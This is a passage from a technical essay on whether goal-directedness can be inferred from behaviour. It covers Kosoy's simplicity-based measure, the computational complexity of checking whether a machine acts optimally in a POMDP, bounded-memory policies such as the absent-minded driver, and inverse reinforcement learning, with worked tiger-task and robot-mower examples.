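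The first two steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair is written as a single character. The third relies on human judgement about what counts as a bias. But the fourth step is enough by itself to show that simplicity can't identify the goal. This step applies to almost any measure of simplicity, including ones that count computing time, because reversing a sign is quick.

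The table applies the absurd pairs and a reversed pair to the tiger machine. The last column shows the result of using the same reward for $U$ in Kosoy's measure.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the machine | Effect on $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns the machine's policy | Always zero | It wants nothing | Every policy does as well, even the cheapest, so $g$ is at most about zero |
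| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the machine does | It wants to do exactly what it does | $U$ costs about as much as the policy, so $g$ is about zero |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the machine does | It hates what it does but always does it | Every policy does at least as well, so $g$ is at most about zero |
| Minimises the expected total | The tiger task's rewards with signs reversed | It wants to meet the tiger but plans perfectly to avoid it | Every policy does at least as well, so $g$ is at most about zero |

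Kosoy's measure rules out all four because it fixes the planner, always scoring a policy by how well it *maximises* $U$. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, since Kosoy's measure includes one.

The assumption is reasonable for a system that is good at maximising something, but less reasonable for a person with systematic biases. Suppose a student always starts revising the night before an exam. The student may want good marks and be bad at planning, or may enjoy the rush. If the second explanation sets a standard that is harder to meet with few resources, that explanation gets the higher $g$, whether or not it is true.

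A high $g$ also does not guarantee that only one set of beliefs and goals fits the system. Kosoy conjectured that if two sets both give a policy a high enough $g$, then the best policy for one does almost as well as possible on the other. If that were true, an observer could serve the system's goal without knowing exactly what it was. But Kosoy now thinks the conjecture is probably false as stated, although another version might hold.

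### How hard is $g$ to compute?

Kosoy also found a version of $g$ that ignores computing time. It replaces $C$ with $K$, and $\zeta_0$ with the Solomonoff prior, a weighted mixture of all computable environments that favours the simple ones. No algorithm can compute this mixture, so "the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" need not correspond to any program, and the objection to the first attempt no longer applies. (Charging for a full description of $\zeta$ would bring it back.)

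However, nobody can calculate this version. Suppose a program could compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. We could write another program that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. That program would need perhaps a few thousand bits, yet it would print a string that no program of under a million bits can print. So no program can compute $K$. We can still find upper limits on $K(x)$ by running all programs side by side and noting the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. But to show that $g$ is high, we need a lower limit on the complexity of every policy that does as well. Rice's theorem also rules out an algorithm that decides from a policy's code whether its $g$ exceeds a given level, as long as some computable policies exceed it and others don't.

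The version based on $C$ is more manageable. If every resource has a positive weight, only finitely many programs have $C$ below a given bound, so a search for the program with the lowest $C$ eventually ends. Kosoy listed the complexity of evaluating this $g$ as an open problem, both for algorithms that can only query the policy and for those given the policy's program or automaton.

Deciding whether a system is goal-directed by querying it can take exponentially many attempts in the worst case. Suppose one machine always gives the same output, and a second does the same unless its first 30 binary inputs form a particular sequence, after which it plays excellent chess. The second can have a much higher $g$, because an interpreter can attribute to it the belief that the sequence will come. Someone who doesn't know the sequence needs about half a billion attempts on average to tell the machines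 apart, and each extra input in the sequence doubles that number.

When the program is given, the closest well-studied comparison is the minimum circuit size problem. Its input is a table that lists a function's output for every combination of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, together with a number $s$. The task is to decide whether any circuit with at most $s$ gates computes the function. The problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed circuit against the table. Whether it is NP-complete has been an open question for decades, but cryptography gives reason to think it is hard. Cryptographers use small circuits whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, whereas a truly random function of 20 inputs almost certainly needs tens of thousands of gates. A fast algorithm for minimum circuit size would therefore distinguish the cryptographic functions from random ones and break the cryptography.

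Part of evaluating $g$ is finding the policy that uses the fewest resources while doing at least as well as $\pi$ on a given task. The circuit problem is a special case, in which the environment sends $n$ random bits and gives a reward of 1 if the policy replies with the value of some function $f$ on those bits. If $\pi$ computes $f$, only policies that compute $f$ correctly on every input do as well. If gates are the only resource counted, the one that uses the fewest is the smallest circuit for $f$.

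This doesn't prove that evaluating $g$ is hard, because $g$ takes the best result over all goals and beliefs, and the goal in this example is as complicated as the policy. But the full question looks harder than the circuit problem, because it asks whether there is a goal and a set of beliefs for which every policy that takes little compute does worse than $\pi$. Problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy have this "there exists, for every" form. Even then, comparing two policies may take more than polynomial time, since it requires computing each one's expected reward.

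## Checking a proposed interpretation

In the checking problem, the machine, the POMDP and the map from machine states to beliefs are given. Biehl and Virgo wrote that one can "in principle" carry out this check. Checking the Bayesian condition takes only simple arithmetic, but checking that the actions are optimal requires showing that no other policy does better. For tasks that never end, no algorithm can do that in every case.

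### Testing the beliefs

A checker has to compare the updated belief with the map's once for each machine state and input, which makes ten comparisons for the tiger machine. In state 1, for example, the map gives a probability of 17/20 that the tiger is on the left. After a noise on the left, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\frac{17}{20}\cdot\frac{17}{20}}{\frac{17}{20}\cdot\frac{17}{20}+\frac{3}{20}\cdot\frac{3}{20}} = \frac{289}{298},$$

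so the map has to assign exactly 289/298 to state 2. The 0.97 used so far is a rounded figure, and a map that really contained 97/100 would fail.

The number of multiplications grows with the number of machine states, the number of inputs and the square of the number of hidden states. A machine with 1,000 states and ten inputs, interpreted with 100 hidden states, needs about 100 million multiplications, which is a small job for a laptop. The fractions stay short because each update starts from a belief listed in the map, not from the result of an earlier update.

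### Testing the actions when nothing is hidden

Testing optimality is also easy if the system can see the whole state of its task. Take a robot mower that can always tell whether its blade is sharp. It has two actions:

| Blade | Action | Reward | Blade afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Mow | 10 | Sharp or blunt, with equal probability |
| Blunt | Mow | 4 | Blunt |
| Either | Sharpen | −3 | Sharp |

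Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the mower mows when the blade is sharp and sharpens it when it is blunt. Its expected totals from the two states satisfy two linear equations:

$$V(\text{sharp}) = 10 + 0.9\left[\tfrac12 V(\text{sharp}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{blunt})\right], \qquad V(\text{blunt}) = -3 + 0.9\,V(\text{sharp}).$$

The solution is about 59.7 for a sharp blade and 50.7 for a blunt one. We can test each alternative by using it for a single step and then returning to the mower's own rule. Sharpening a sharp blade gives −3 + 0.9 × 59.7, or 50.7, which is less than 59.7. Mowing with a blunt blade gives 4 + 0.9 × 50.7, or 49.6, which is less than 50.7. Neither change helps, which proves that the mower's policy is optimal.

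In general, the test is whether the policy's own totals satisfy Bellman's inequalities,

$$V(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Single-step changes are enough, even though a rival policy could depart from the mower's at every step. We can apply the inequality again to each $V(s')$ on the right, using the rival's actions throughout. After $t$ rounds, $V(s)$ is at least the rival's expected reward over $t$ steps plus a remainder multiplied by $\gamma^t$. This last term goes to zero as $t$ grows, so the rival's total can't exceed $V(s)$.

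A proposed interpretation can also fail the test. If mowing with a blunt blade earned 6 instead of 4, trying it once would give 51.6, and the mower would be wrong to sharpen.

A task with 60 states and two actions has $2^{60}$ policies of this kind, more than a billion billion, but checking one takes only 60 linear equations and 60 comparisons. Even finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that this problem is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in P, whether the task has a fixed number of steps or continues forever with discounted or average rewards. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) cautioned that efficiency in theory had not yet produced fast practical algorithms for large tasks.

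### What changes when part of the state is hidden

Hidden states do not make it much harder to calculate a given machine's expected total reward. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) note that a policy with a fixed set of memory states behaves like a memoryless policy in a larger task, whose states are pairs of a hidden state and a memory state. The tiger machine has five memory states and the task has two hidden states, so its expected total reward can be found by solving ten linear equations.

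Comparing the machine's action with the alternatives is difficult because a different action can lead to a belief that the machine never reaches. The tiger machine always opens a door at a lead of 2. To check whether it should have listened again, we need the value of a lead of 3, which corresponds to no state of the machine. The earlier figure of 24.4 for listening at a lead of 2 used a value of 27.8 for a lead of 3, which assumes that the agent would open the door there. To confirm that opening the door is the best action at 3, we need the value of a lead of 4, and so on without end.

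For the tiger task, one calculation covers all the remaining leads. An agent that opens a door at every lead of 2 or more has an expected total of at most 10 + 0.95 × 19.4, or 28.4. Listening once and then following this rule is therefore worth at most −1 + 0.95 × 28.4, or 26.0. Opening the door is worth 27.8 at a lead of 3 and more at higher leads, so opening is better than listening at every lead of 3 or more.

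Not every POMDP has such a shortcut. In the tiger task, many histories lead to the same belief, but in other POMDPs every history can lead to a different one. With two possible observations at each step, a complete plan for 100 steps must specify an action for about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ sequences of observations.

*Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) treats evaluating a policy and deciding whether a good enough policy exists as separate problems. Evaluation takes polynomial time for a small machine and a task given as tables. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the existence problem is PSPACE-complete when the system only partly observes the state.

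Lusena and colleagues state a version of this theorem precisely. Tables list the POMDP's states, transitions and rewards, and the task starts in a known state. It runs for as many steps as it has states, although any polynomial number would do. Rewards are undiscounted and may be negative, and a policy may depend on all observations so far. The problem is to decide whether any policy has an expected total reward above zero.

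An algorithm can answer this in polynomial memory by exploring the tree of possible histories one branch at a time and reusing the memory from finished branches. The proof of hardness starts from a game in which a player's choices and coin flips alternately set yes-or-no variables. The player wins if the final values meet a list of conditions, such as "$x_1$ is yes or $x_4$ is no". Deciding whether the player can win with probability above one half is PSPACE-complete.

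To turn the game into a POMDP, we need hidden states that track whether the conditions hold. With 100 variables, storing every value would take $2^{100}$ states. Lusena and colleagues' construction stores the value of a single variable, drawn at random and hidden from the agent. After the variables have their values, the agent has to state them again as each condition comes up, and it gets no reward if it changes its answer for the stored variable. Because the agent doesn't know which variable is stored, changing any answer risks losing the reward. A fairly small table can therefore enforce the rules of a very large game.

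Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that there is probably no efficient way to *run* an optimal policy in tasks of this kind, even after unlimited preparation. A program that has to choose each action quickly is therefore unlikely to be exactly optimal on all such tasks.

### A machine that only stops

These theorems are about finding a good policy. A checker already has a machine to examine, but a short reduction shows that having it does not help much.

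Take any POMDP and any number $v$, and add a new starting state where the action "stop" gives a reward of $v$ and ends the task, while all other actions give no reward and lead to the original starting state. At later steps, "stop" has the same effect as one of the ordinary actions. Now consider a two-state machine that outputs "stop", moves to its second state whatever the input, and stays there. The map assigns the first state certainty that the task is about to begin, and the second state certainty that the task is over. These beliefs pass the Bayesian test, so we only need to check the action.

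Stopping is optimal exactly when no policy in the original task has an expected total above $v$. Checking this trivial machine therefore also decides whether any policy exceeds $v$, which we know is PSPACE-hard. The "yes" and "no" answers are swapped, but this doesn't matter because PSPACE is closed under complement. The check is also in PSPACE, because we can compute a machine's expected total and then decide whether any policy exceeds it, all in polynomial memory. So checking an interpretation is PSPACE-complete for tasks given as tables with a polynomial number of steps.

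This conclusion is inferred from the published theorems and is not itself a published theorem. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) uses a closely related method, adding an initial state to a POMDP to find its best achievable total by repeated halving.

We can apply the construction to the tiger task. Suppose the agent can walk away at the start for a fixed payment, or else begin the usual task one step later. The usual task is worth 19.4, or 18.4 after one step of discounting. A machine that walks away is therefore optimal if the payment is 19 but not if it is 18. Checking whether the machine is optimal requires solving the tiger task, even though the machine itself contains nothing about doors, noises or tigers.

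The difficulty lies in the supposed environment, not in the machine. If the POMDP, its starting belief and the number of steps are fixed and only the machine varies, a machine is optimal if and only if its total reward equals the most that any policy can achieve. Anyone who knows this maximum can check a machine of any size in polynomial time, provided that a table lists its states, but finding the maximum may take exponential time.

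The "stop" argument works for other kinds of task too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the existence problem is NP-complete if the system observes nothing. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, report results for tasks in which the system sees everything and a short description replaces the table of states. Some of these problems are complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The last column of the table below gives the consequence for checking a machine.

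| What the system sees | Number of steps | Encoding of the task | Can any policy do better than a given amount? | Checking a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Limited, or unlimited with discounted or average rewards | Explicit | P-complete | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | Limited | Explicit | NP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Part of the state | Limited | Explicit | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard |
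| Everything | Limited | Succinct | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard |
| Everything | Unlimited | Succinct | EXP-complete | EXP-hard |

The result in the last row is stronger than the others because it holds whether or not P equals NP. Mathematicians have proved that P and EXP differ, so no polynomial-time method can check every machine in such tasks.

With a succinct task, even calculating exactly how well a simple machine performs becomes hard. Littman and colleagues showed that evaluating a fixed list of actions is PP-complete. PP contains questions of the form "do more than half of all possible coin-flip sequences lead to success?", where any one sequence is quick to check but there may be exponentially many. This matters less in practice, because ten thousand simulated runs nearly always estimate the success rate to within about one percentage point. But simulating the machine does not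 show whether another policy would do better.

### Does it help to ask for less than perfection?

Real systems are rarely optimal, so an auditor might be content to know that a machine earns, say, at least half the reward that the best policy would. Lusena and colleagues showed that the difficulty remains for POMDPs given as tables, with a limited number of steps and no negative rewards. For any fixed fraction, even 1%, a polynomial-time algorithm that always estimates the best total reward to within that fraction exists only if P equals PSPACE.

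The proof repeats the variable-setting game many times. Once the hidden states expose an agent's lie, the agent earns nothing in later rounds, so lying brings only a limited gain, however many rounds there are. If the player has a good strategy, an honest agent can collect a reward in about half of the rounds (most of the others end early by chance). If not, an honest agent collects very little. The number of rounds can be chosen to make the ratio between these two totals as large as the proof requires.

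The "stop" argument also applies here. If we set $v$ at 1% of the larger total, stopping is optimal when the player has no good strategy, and earns less than 1% of the best total when the player has one. It is therefore PSPACE-hard even to tell an optimal machine from one that earns less than 1% of what it could. This too is an inference from the theorem.

These results hold for the hardest POMDPs of each size. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may come close to the best total on many others, and some restricted classes of POMDP have faster methods with guarantees. Checking also gets easier if we only ask whether a machine does as well as every other policy with a given small amount of memory. If the answer is no, a better policy of that size is a short proof.

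### Tasks that never end

Biehl and Virgo's definition uses endless tasks with discounted rewards, and McGregor and colleagues set no time limit for success. The exact question is undecidable for such tasks. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can always decide whether a POMDP has a policy that earns more than a given amount. Their result covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards.

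The proof starts from a known undecidable problem about machines that read a string of letters and move at random between states. The problem is to decide whether some string makes such a machine end in an "accepting" state with probability above a given threshold, such as one half. The version below turns that problem into a check on a machine.

An agent observes nothing. At each step it can type a letter, which changes the hidden state at random, or wait, which changes nothing and earns nothing. It can also submit, which ends the task and pays 1 if the hidden state is accepting and −1 if it is not. If the agent submits after $n$ steps and the state is accepting with probability $p$, its expected total is

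$$\gamma^n\,[\,p - (1-p)\,] = \gamma^n (2p-1),$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above one half. Discounting makes the total smaller but never changes its sign.

We interpret a one-state machine that always waits as certain that the hidden state is still the starting one. This belief is correct because waiting changes nothing. The machine earns zero, so it is optimal if and only if no string of letters raises $p$ above one half. No algorithm can decide that for every such task, so no algorithm can carry out Biehl and Virgo's check for every finite machine and POMDP, even if the machine is limited to one state.

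Planning with discounted rewards is undecidable even though discounting lets us approximate the best total to any accuracy. In the tiger task, where no reward or penalty exceeds 100, all the rewards after step 149 together change the total by less than 1. We could therefore find the best total to within 1 by considering only plans of 149 steps, and get closer by considering longer plans.

Some published summaries overstate the conflict. Approximating the best discounted total is decidable, and only the exact comparison is undecidable. Yet in the abstract of *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning…* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon say that their results also apply to approximation, without excluding discounted rewards. Lusena and colleagues likewise list infinite-horizon approximation as uncomputable in their overview, without naming the type of reward. But the theorem they prove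 is about average rewards, and the 2003 paper by Madani and colleagues limits its claim about approximation to undiscounted objectives.

Practical methods use this. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe an algorithm called heuristic search value iteration, which keeps an upper and lower bound on the best total and stops when the gap between them is small enough. In their experiments, on a related task, they ran it until the gap was 0.001 or an hour had passed.

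Without discounting, the future never stops mattering. McGregor and colleagues' goal of succeeding at least once has no discounting, since a success after a million steps counts as much as one after ten. If a finite table describes the teleo-environment, the "stop" argument shows that no algorithm can always decide whether a policy is optimal for it. Approximation does not help in this case either.

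With discounting, the difficulty is confirming that a machine's total ties with the best possible total. Suppose a long calculation shows that the best total in the typing task lies between zero and a trillionth. Perhaps no string works, or one does but is so long that discounting has reduced its value almost to nothing. A longer calculation will eventually find a string that beats the waiting machine if one exists, but if none does, the upper bound may keep falling towards zero without ever reaching it. The same problem arises with any optimal machine, because its total equals the best total, and bounds that only get closer to that total can't confirm that the two are equal.

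This problem didn't arise for the tiger machine because one argument covered every possible lead. No general method of proof can do the same for every optimal machine. If one could, an algorithm could search for such a proof and for a better policy at the same time. One of the two searches would always succeed, and the question would be decidable after all. For tasks with a limited number of steps, a proof of optimality always exists, though it may be extremely long. Interactive proofs, in which the checker asks a more powerful prover random questions, can make even these long proofs quick to check.

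An auditor can avoid the undecidable cases by allowing some tolerance. For any finite machine and discounted POMDP, an algorithm can report either that the machine's total is within 1.1 of the best or that it falls short by more than 1. If both are true, it may report either one. The computation can still take very long. The tiger task has $6^{149}$ (about $10^{116}$) sequences of actions and observations over 149 steps, and the calculation is feasible only because these sequences lead to at most 299 different beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the same accuracy would require looking about 11,500 steps ahead.

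## Systems with limited memory and computing power

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that there is probably no efficient way to act optimally in every partly observed task. A definition of goal-directedness that requires exact optimality will therefore exclude nearly every system that handles complex tasks. For example, a chess program that loses one game in a thousand doesn't play optimally, but few people would deny that its goal is to win.

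One solution is to compare a system only with others that have similar limits. Let $T$ be a class of policies, such as all those a five-state machine can carry out. McGregor and colleagues call a policy in $T$ optimal within $T$ if no other policy in $T$ has a higher probability of success. The same definition works for POMDPs, with expected reward in place of the probability of success. This is a form of bounded rationality, which means making good decisions with limited resources. The main alternative is to penalize a policy for the resources it uses, as Kosoy's measure does.

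A small enough class makes the definition too lenient. If $T$ contains only the system's own policy, every goal fits. Even a reasonable-looking class can give odd results. A memoryless policy chooses each action from the latest observation alone, and in the tiger task the best such policy never opens a door. Opening one after a single noise has an expected reward of −6.5 at best, so listening forever is better, at −1 a step for a discounted total of −20. A machine that always outputs C is therefore optimal within this class for a goal that includes getting the reward. Kaelbling (1996) gives a similar example, in which an agent has to reach a printer and every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. Such an interpretation is informative only if the class is chosen for an independent reason, such as the amount of memory the system physically has.

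### The absent-minded driver

Limited memory can make it rational to act at random. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of a puzzle from game theory, in which a driver wants to take the second of infinitely many identical exits on a motorway. The driver has no memory, so he can't tell which exit he has reached.

A driver who always turns leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns drives on forever, so both deterministic policies fail. A driver who turns with probability $q$ at each exit has to pass the first and take the second, which happens with probability

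$$(1-q)\,q = \tfrac14 - \left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

This is 21% for $q = 0.3$ and reaches its maximum of 25% only at $q = 0.5$. Tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. With two memory states, a driver could pass one exit, take the next and always succeed.

The earlier proof that a random policy is never the only optimal one doesn't apply here, because it requires fixing the result of one coin toss without changing the others. A driver who chooses "turn" at one exit chooses it at all of them.

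Tossing a coin also stops being the driver's best policy after the first exit. From there, a driver who tosses a coin has a 50% chance of taking the second exit, while one who turns with probability 0.99 has a 99% chance. That driver is just as forgetful, and does worse overall only because of the 99% chance of leaving at the first exit.

### When optimality lasts

McGregor and colleagues found that this cannot happen in a class of policies that is closed under splicing. To splice two policies, we follow the first until a particular history of inputs and outputs has occurred, and then do what the second would do after that history. A class is closed under splicing if splicing any two of its policies always gives a policy in the class. In such a class, a policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal after every history, for the updated environment and among the policies that could have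 produced the same history. Otherwise, splicing in a better continuation would have given a better policy from the start.

The class of all policies is closed under splicing, and so is the class of deterministic policies. If there are at least two possible outputs, the class of policies that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can carry out is not closed, because switching at a particular moment takes memory. Closure is sufficient for optimality to last, but apparently not necessary. McGregor and colleagues say, without a formal proof, that optimality also lasts among policies that may toss only one coin, although this class is not closed.

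To show that the driver is not a special case, they also constructed a task for every number of memory states. In a small version, each input is randomly 1 or 2, and each output is 1, 2 or 3. The first output must be 3, and each later output must repeat the last input. Each later step brings success with probability 1/2 if the last input was 1 and 1/4 if it was 2. A wrong output removes all further chances of success, unless it is a 3 after the first step, which leaves one more step with a 1/2 chance.

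Three memory states are enough to succeed with certainty. With only two, one state has to produce the 3, so the machine can reliably copy only one of the inputs. A calculation shows that the best two-state machine copies 2, outputs 3 after a 1, and succeeds 80% of the time. McGregor and colleagues name a machine that copies 1 instead, which succeeds 75% of the time. A two-state machine that copies both inputs but outputs 3 instead of 1 in 1% of cases usually fails at the first step, but if it gets past that step, its chance of success is 99.7%.

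Biehl and Virgo's definition tests a machine one state at a time. A machine that makes the best possible use of a small memory may fail that test, so the checker has to compare whole policies.

### What the limit does to the cost of checking

Suppose a POMDP is given as tables, and we want to decide whether a memoryless machine does at least as well as every other deterministic memoryless policy. This problem is in coNP because, when the answer is no, a better policy serves as a short proof. That policy is a table with one action for each observation, and we can confirm that it gets more reward by solving two systems of linear equations.

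Without the limit on memory, the same check is PSPACE-complete for tasks with a polynomial number of steps and undecidable for endless discounted tasks. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) points out that finding a good enough deterministic machine of limited size is in NP, because we can guess the machine and then calculate its expected cost. The coNP bound for limited memory is an inference from this argument, and it also covers machines with several memory states.

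A check in coNP can still take a very long time. The tiger machine has about 2.4 billion rivals with five states, few enough for a computer to go through one by one, but about $6 \times 10^{24}$ with ten states. Vlassis and colleagues credit Littman (1994) with showing that it is NP-complete to decide whether any deterministic memoryless policy keeps the expected cost within a given target. The "stop" construction turns this problem into a check on a machine, as long as the new starting state has its own observation. Checking is therefore coNP-complete, though this too is an inference, not a published theorem.

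A limit on memory can also make checking harder. If the system sees the whole state of its task, comparing it with every policy takes polynomial time. But Vlassis and colleagues note that even then, finding a good enough machine of limited size is NP-hard, so comparing a small machine only with other small machines can take more work.

### Machines that may randomise

Since the driver does best by tossing a coin, a fair comparison for small machines should include alternatives that act at random. Vlassis and colleagues studied "blind" policies, which observe and remember nothing and use the same probabilities at every step, as the driver does. If the policy must be deterministic, we can find the best one by trying each action in turn, but if it can randomise, it is NP-hard to decide whether some blind policy keeps the expected discounted cost of an endless task within a given target.

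In one task of the kind used in the proof, a robot jumps between the eight corners of a cube and gets a penalty of 1 whenever it lands on the corner it came from or one of that corner's three neighbours. It chooses each corner at random, with probabilities that don't change between jumps. If it uses all eight corners equally, it is penalised on half of its jumps. The best it can do is a quarter, by using equally four corners that aren't neighbours of each other. In a larger network where every node has three neighbours, finding the best probabilities gives the size of the largest set of nodes with no two linked, which is NP-hard to compute.

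A "no" may also no longer have a short proof. In some tasks the best probabilities involve square roots, and a rival that is only slightly better might need a huge number of digits to write down. Vlassis and colleagues showed that the blind-policy problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number, a problem whose exact complexity had been open for at least 35 years. They also showed that the blind-policy problem is in PSPACE, so an algorithm can always answer it.

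Some cases are easier. *Stochastic Control via Entropy Compression* (2016) gives a condition under which a randomised memoryless policy reaches its target quickly in tasks where each observation is a yes or a no. But *Open Problem* (Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar, 2016) lists finding even an approximately optimal randomised memoryless policy for average reward as unsolved.

McGregor and colleagues' goal of succeeding at least once is what POMDP researchers call a reachability objective, which means reaching a target state at some point. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, determined the complexity of one version of this problem for policies that may randomise but have a fixed amount of memory. The table lists their result with earlier ones they report. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding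 whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is NP-hard and in PSPACE.

| Can a policy reach the target with probability ... | Any policy | Fixed amount of memory |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1? | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| as close to 1 as we like? | Undecidable | NP-complete (the 2024 result) |
| at least some given number below 1? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

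An example from Asadi and colleagues shows how the first two questions differ. At each step, an agent that observes nothing can wait or commit. Each wait turns a hidden switch from "off" to "on" with probability 1/2, and once on, the switch stays on. Committing wins if the switch is on and loses for good if it is off. A memoryless agent that commits with probability $q$ at each step wins with probability $(1-q)/(1+q)$, which is 82% for $q = 0.1$ and 98% for $q = 0.01$. Smaller values do better, but at $q = 0$ the agent never commits and so never wins. No memoryless policy is therefore optimal, so no memoryless machine counts as having this goal, even if it is almost certain to win.

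For this kind of goal, a machine that succeeds with probability 1 is optimal, because no other machine can do better. This case is easy to check when the machine and the task are given as tables, since an algorithm can calculate the probability of success in polynomial time. The hard comparisons involve machines that sometimes fail.

### Does the system have to do the calculation?

All of this assumes that a system's limits restrict which policies it can follow. Some psychologists have argued that computational hardness doesn't count against describing people as rational, because the description isn't meant as an account of how they think. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare people to birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. People can likewise use simpler methods that happen to succeed, and so act *as if* they had worked out the best action.

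In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) argue that intractability is still a problem even if people only behave as if they compute the rational answer. NP-hardness is a property of the rule that links inputs to the right outputs, whatever process produces them. If the rule is NP-hard, no process, conscious or not, can follow it quickly on every input unless P equals NP. If people use rules of thumb that sometimes give different answers, those rules are the correct description of what they do. Saying that people approximate the rational answer doesn't generally help either, because for many of these problems a good approximation is just as hard to compute.

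They accept that a person could avoid the problem by looking up stored answers, if evolution or learning had already supplied the right response to every input. But people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences and sort objects they have never seen before, and no store could hold all those answers.

The tiger machine is a good test of both positions because it only stores an answer, without representing rewards or comparing actions. Chater and Oaksford are right about a single small task, because someone else can solve it and write the result as a ten-line table, and the machine then acts exactly as if it had done the calculation.

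The stored answer also works for some other tasks. If only the accuracy of listening changes, the five-state machine remains optimal for any accuracy between 84% and 96%. At 65%, however, its expected total is about −75, far worse than the −20 from never opening a door. This fits the version of "as if" that van Rooij and colleagues defend, in which a system can match the rational rule over the normal range of inputs, where the rule is easy to compute, and depart from it elsewhere. They suggest using the methods of fixed-parameter tractability to find that range, by looking for features of the input that stay small in ordinary life.

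A system that has to handle many different tasks cannot store an answer for each one. Suppose a machine receives a 100-bit description of a task and has to decide whether to take part. A table of answers would need $2^{100}$ entries, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, so the machine has to compute at least some answers as needed. If the tasks are hard enough, it will get some of them wrong, as van Rooij and colleagues argue.

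A stored answer also doesn't help an observer, who still has to solve the tiger task to check the machine that walks away in exchange for a payment. Whoever worked out the answer could save the observer that effort by supplying a proof with the machine, but evolution and training don't normally produce one.

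## Searching for an unknown goal, and for unknown beliefs

Checking starts from a proposed goal. Without one, an observer has to search infinitely many possible rewards. This search is easy if the environment is known and the system can see all of it. It becomes harder when the system may have several goals. Nobody has worked out exactly how hard the search is when the system's beliefs are also unknown.

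### Rewards that fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. Requiring one policy to do at least as well as another therefore gives a linear inequality in those rewards.

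Take the robot mower, which mows when its blade is sharp and sharpens the blade when it is blunt. Let $a$ be the reward for mowing with a sharp blade and $d$ the reward for sharpening a blunt one. Let $b$ and $c$ be the rewards for the two things it never does, which are sharpening a sharp blade and mowing with a blunt one. Testing the same single-step changes as before, but with unknown rewards, gives

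$$29b \le 20a + 9d, \qquad 29c \le 18a + 11d.$$

The earlier rewards ($a = 10$, $b = -3$, $c = 4$, $d = -3$) satisfy both inequalities. Each single-step change gives one inequality, and linear programming, a standard method for such problems, solves them all in polynomial time.

However, constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities, as Komanduru and Honorio note for the all-zero reward in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The inequalities therefore have to be strict, so that the policy is the only optimal one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the policy as far as possible from other policies. A linear program can do this by maximising the smallest gap $\varepsilon$ between the two sides of any inequality, with all rewards kept between −1 and 1. If the largest possible $\varepsilon$ is zero, no reward makes the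 policy the only optimal one.

Even strict inequalities allow the reward for copying the policy ($a = d = 1$, $b = c = 0$), so the question is only informative if we restrict the rewards further. In the simplest version of Ng and Russell's method, the reward depends on the state alone, so $a = b = x$ for a sharp blade and $c = d = y$ for a blunt one. Mowing with a sharp blade is then optimal only if a blunt blade is rewarded at least as much as a sharp one ($x \le y$), and sharpening a blunt blade is optimal only if the reverse holds ($y \le x$). Only constant rewards satisfy both inequalities.

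This also makes it easy to rule goals out. The strict versions, $x < y$ and $y < x$, add up to $x + y < x + y$, which is impossible. Whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum gives a contradiction like this, and an algorithm can find the weights in polynomial time. The weights are a short proof that no permitted reward fits.

If one reward function fits a system's behaviour, infinitely many do, because doubling every reward doesn't affect the fit. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) therefore treat the whole set of fitting reward functions as the answer.

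### Goals that no reward can express

An observer may know more than one policy. For example, a designer might say which other policies would have served the purpose just as well. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when a reward can capture such information. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything earlier. They considered three ways to describe a task without mentioning rewards:

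- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of these optimal and every other policy worse. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
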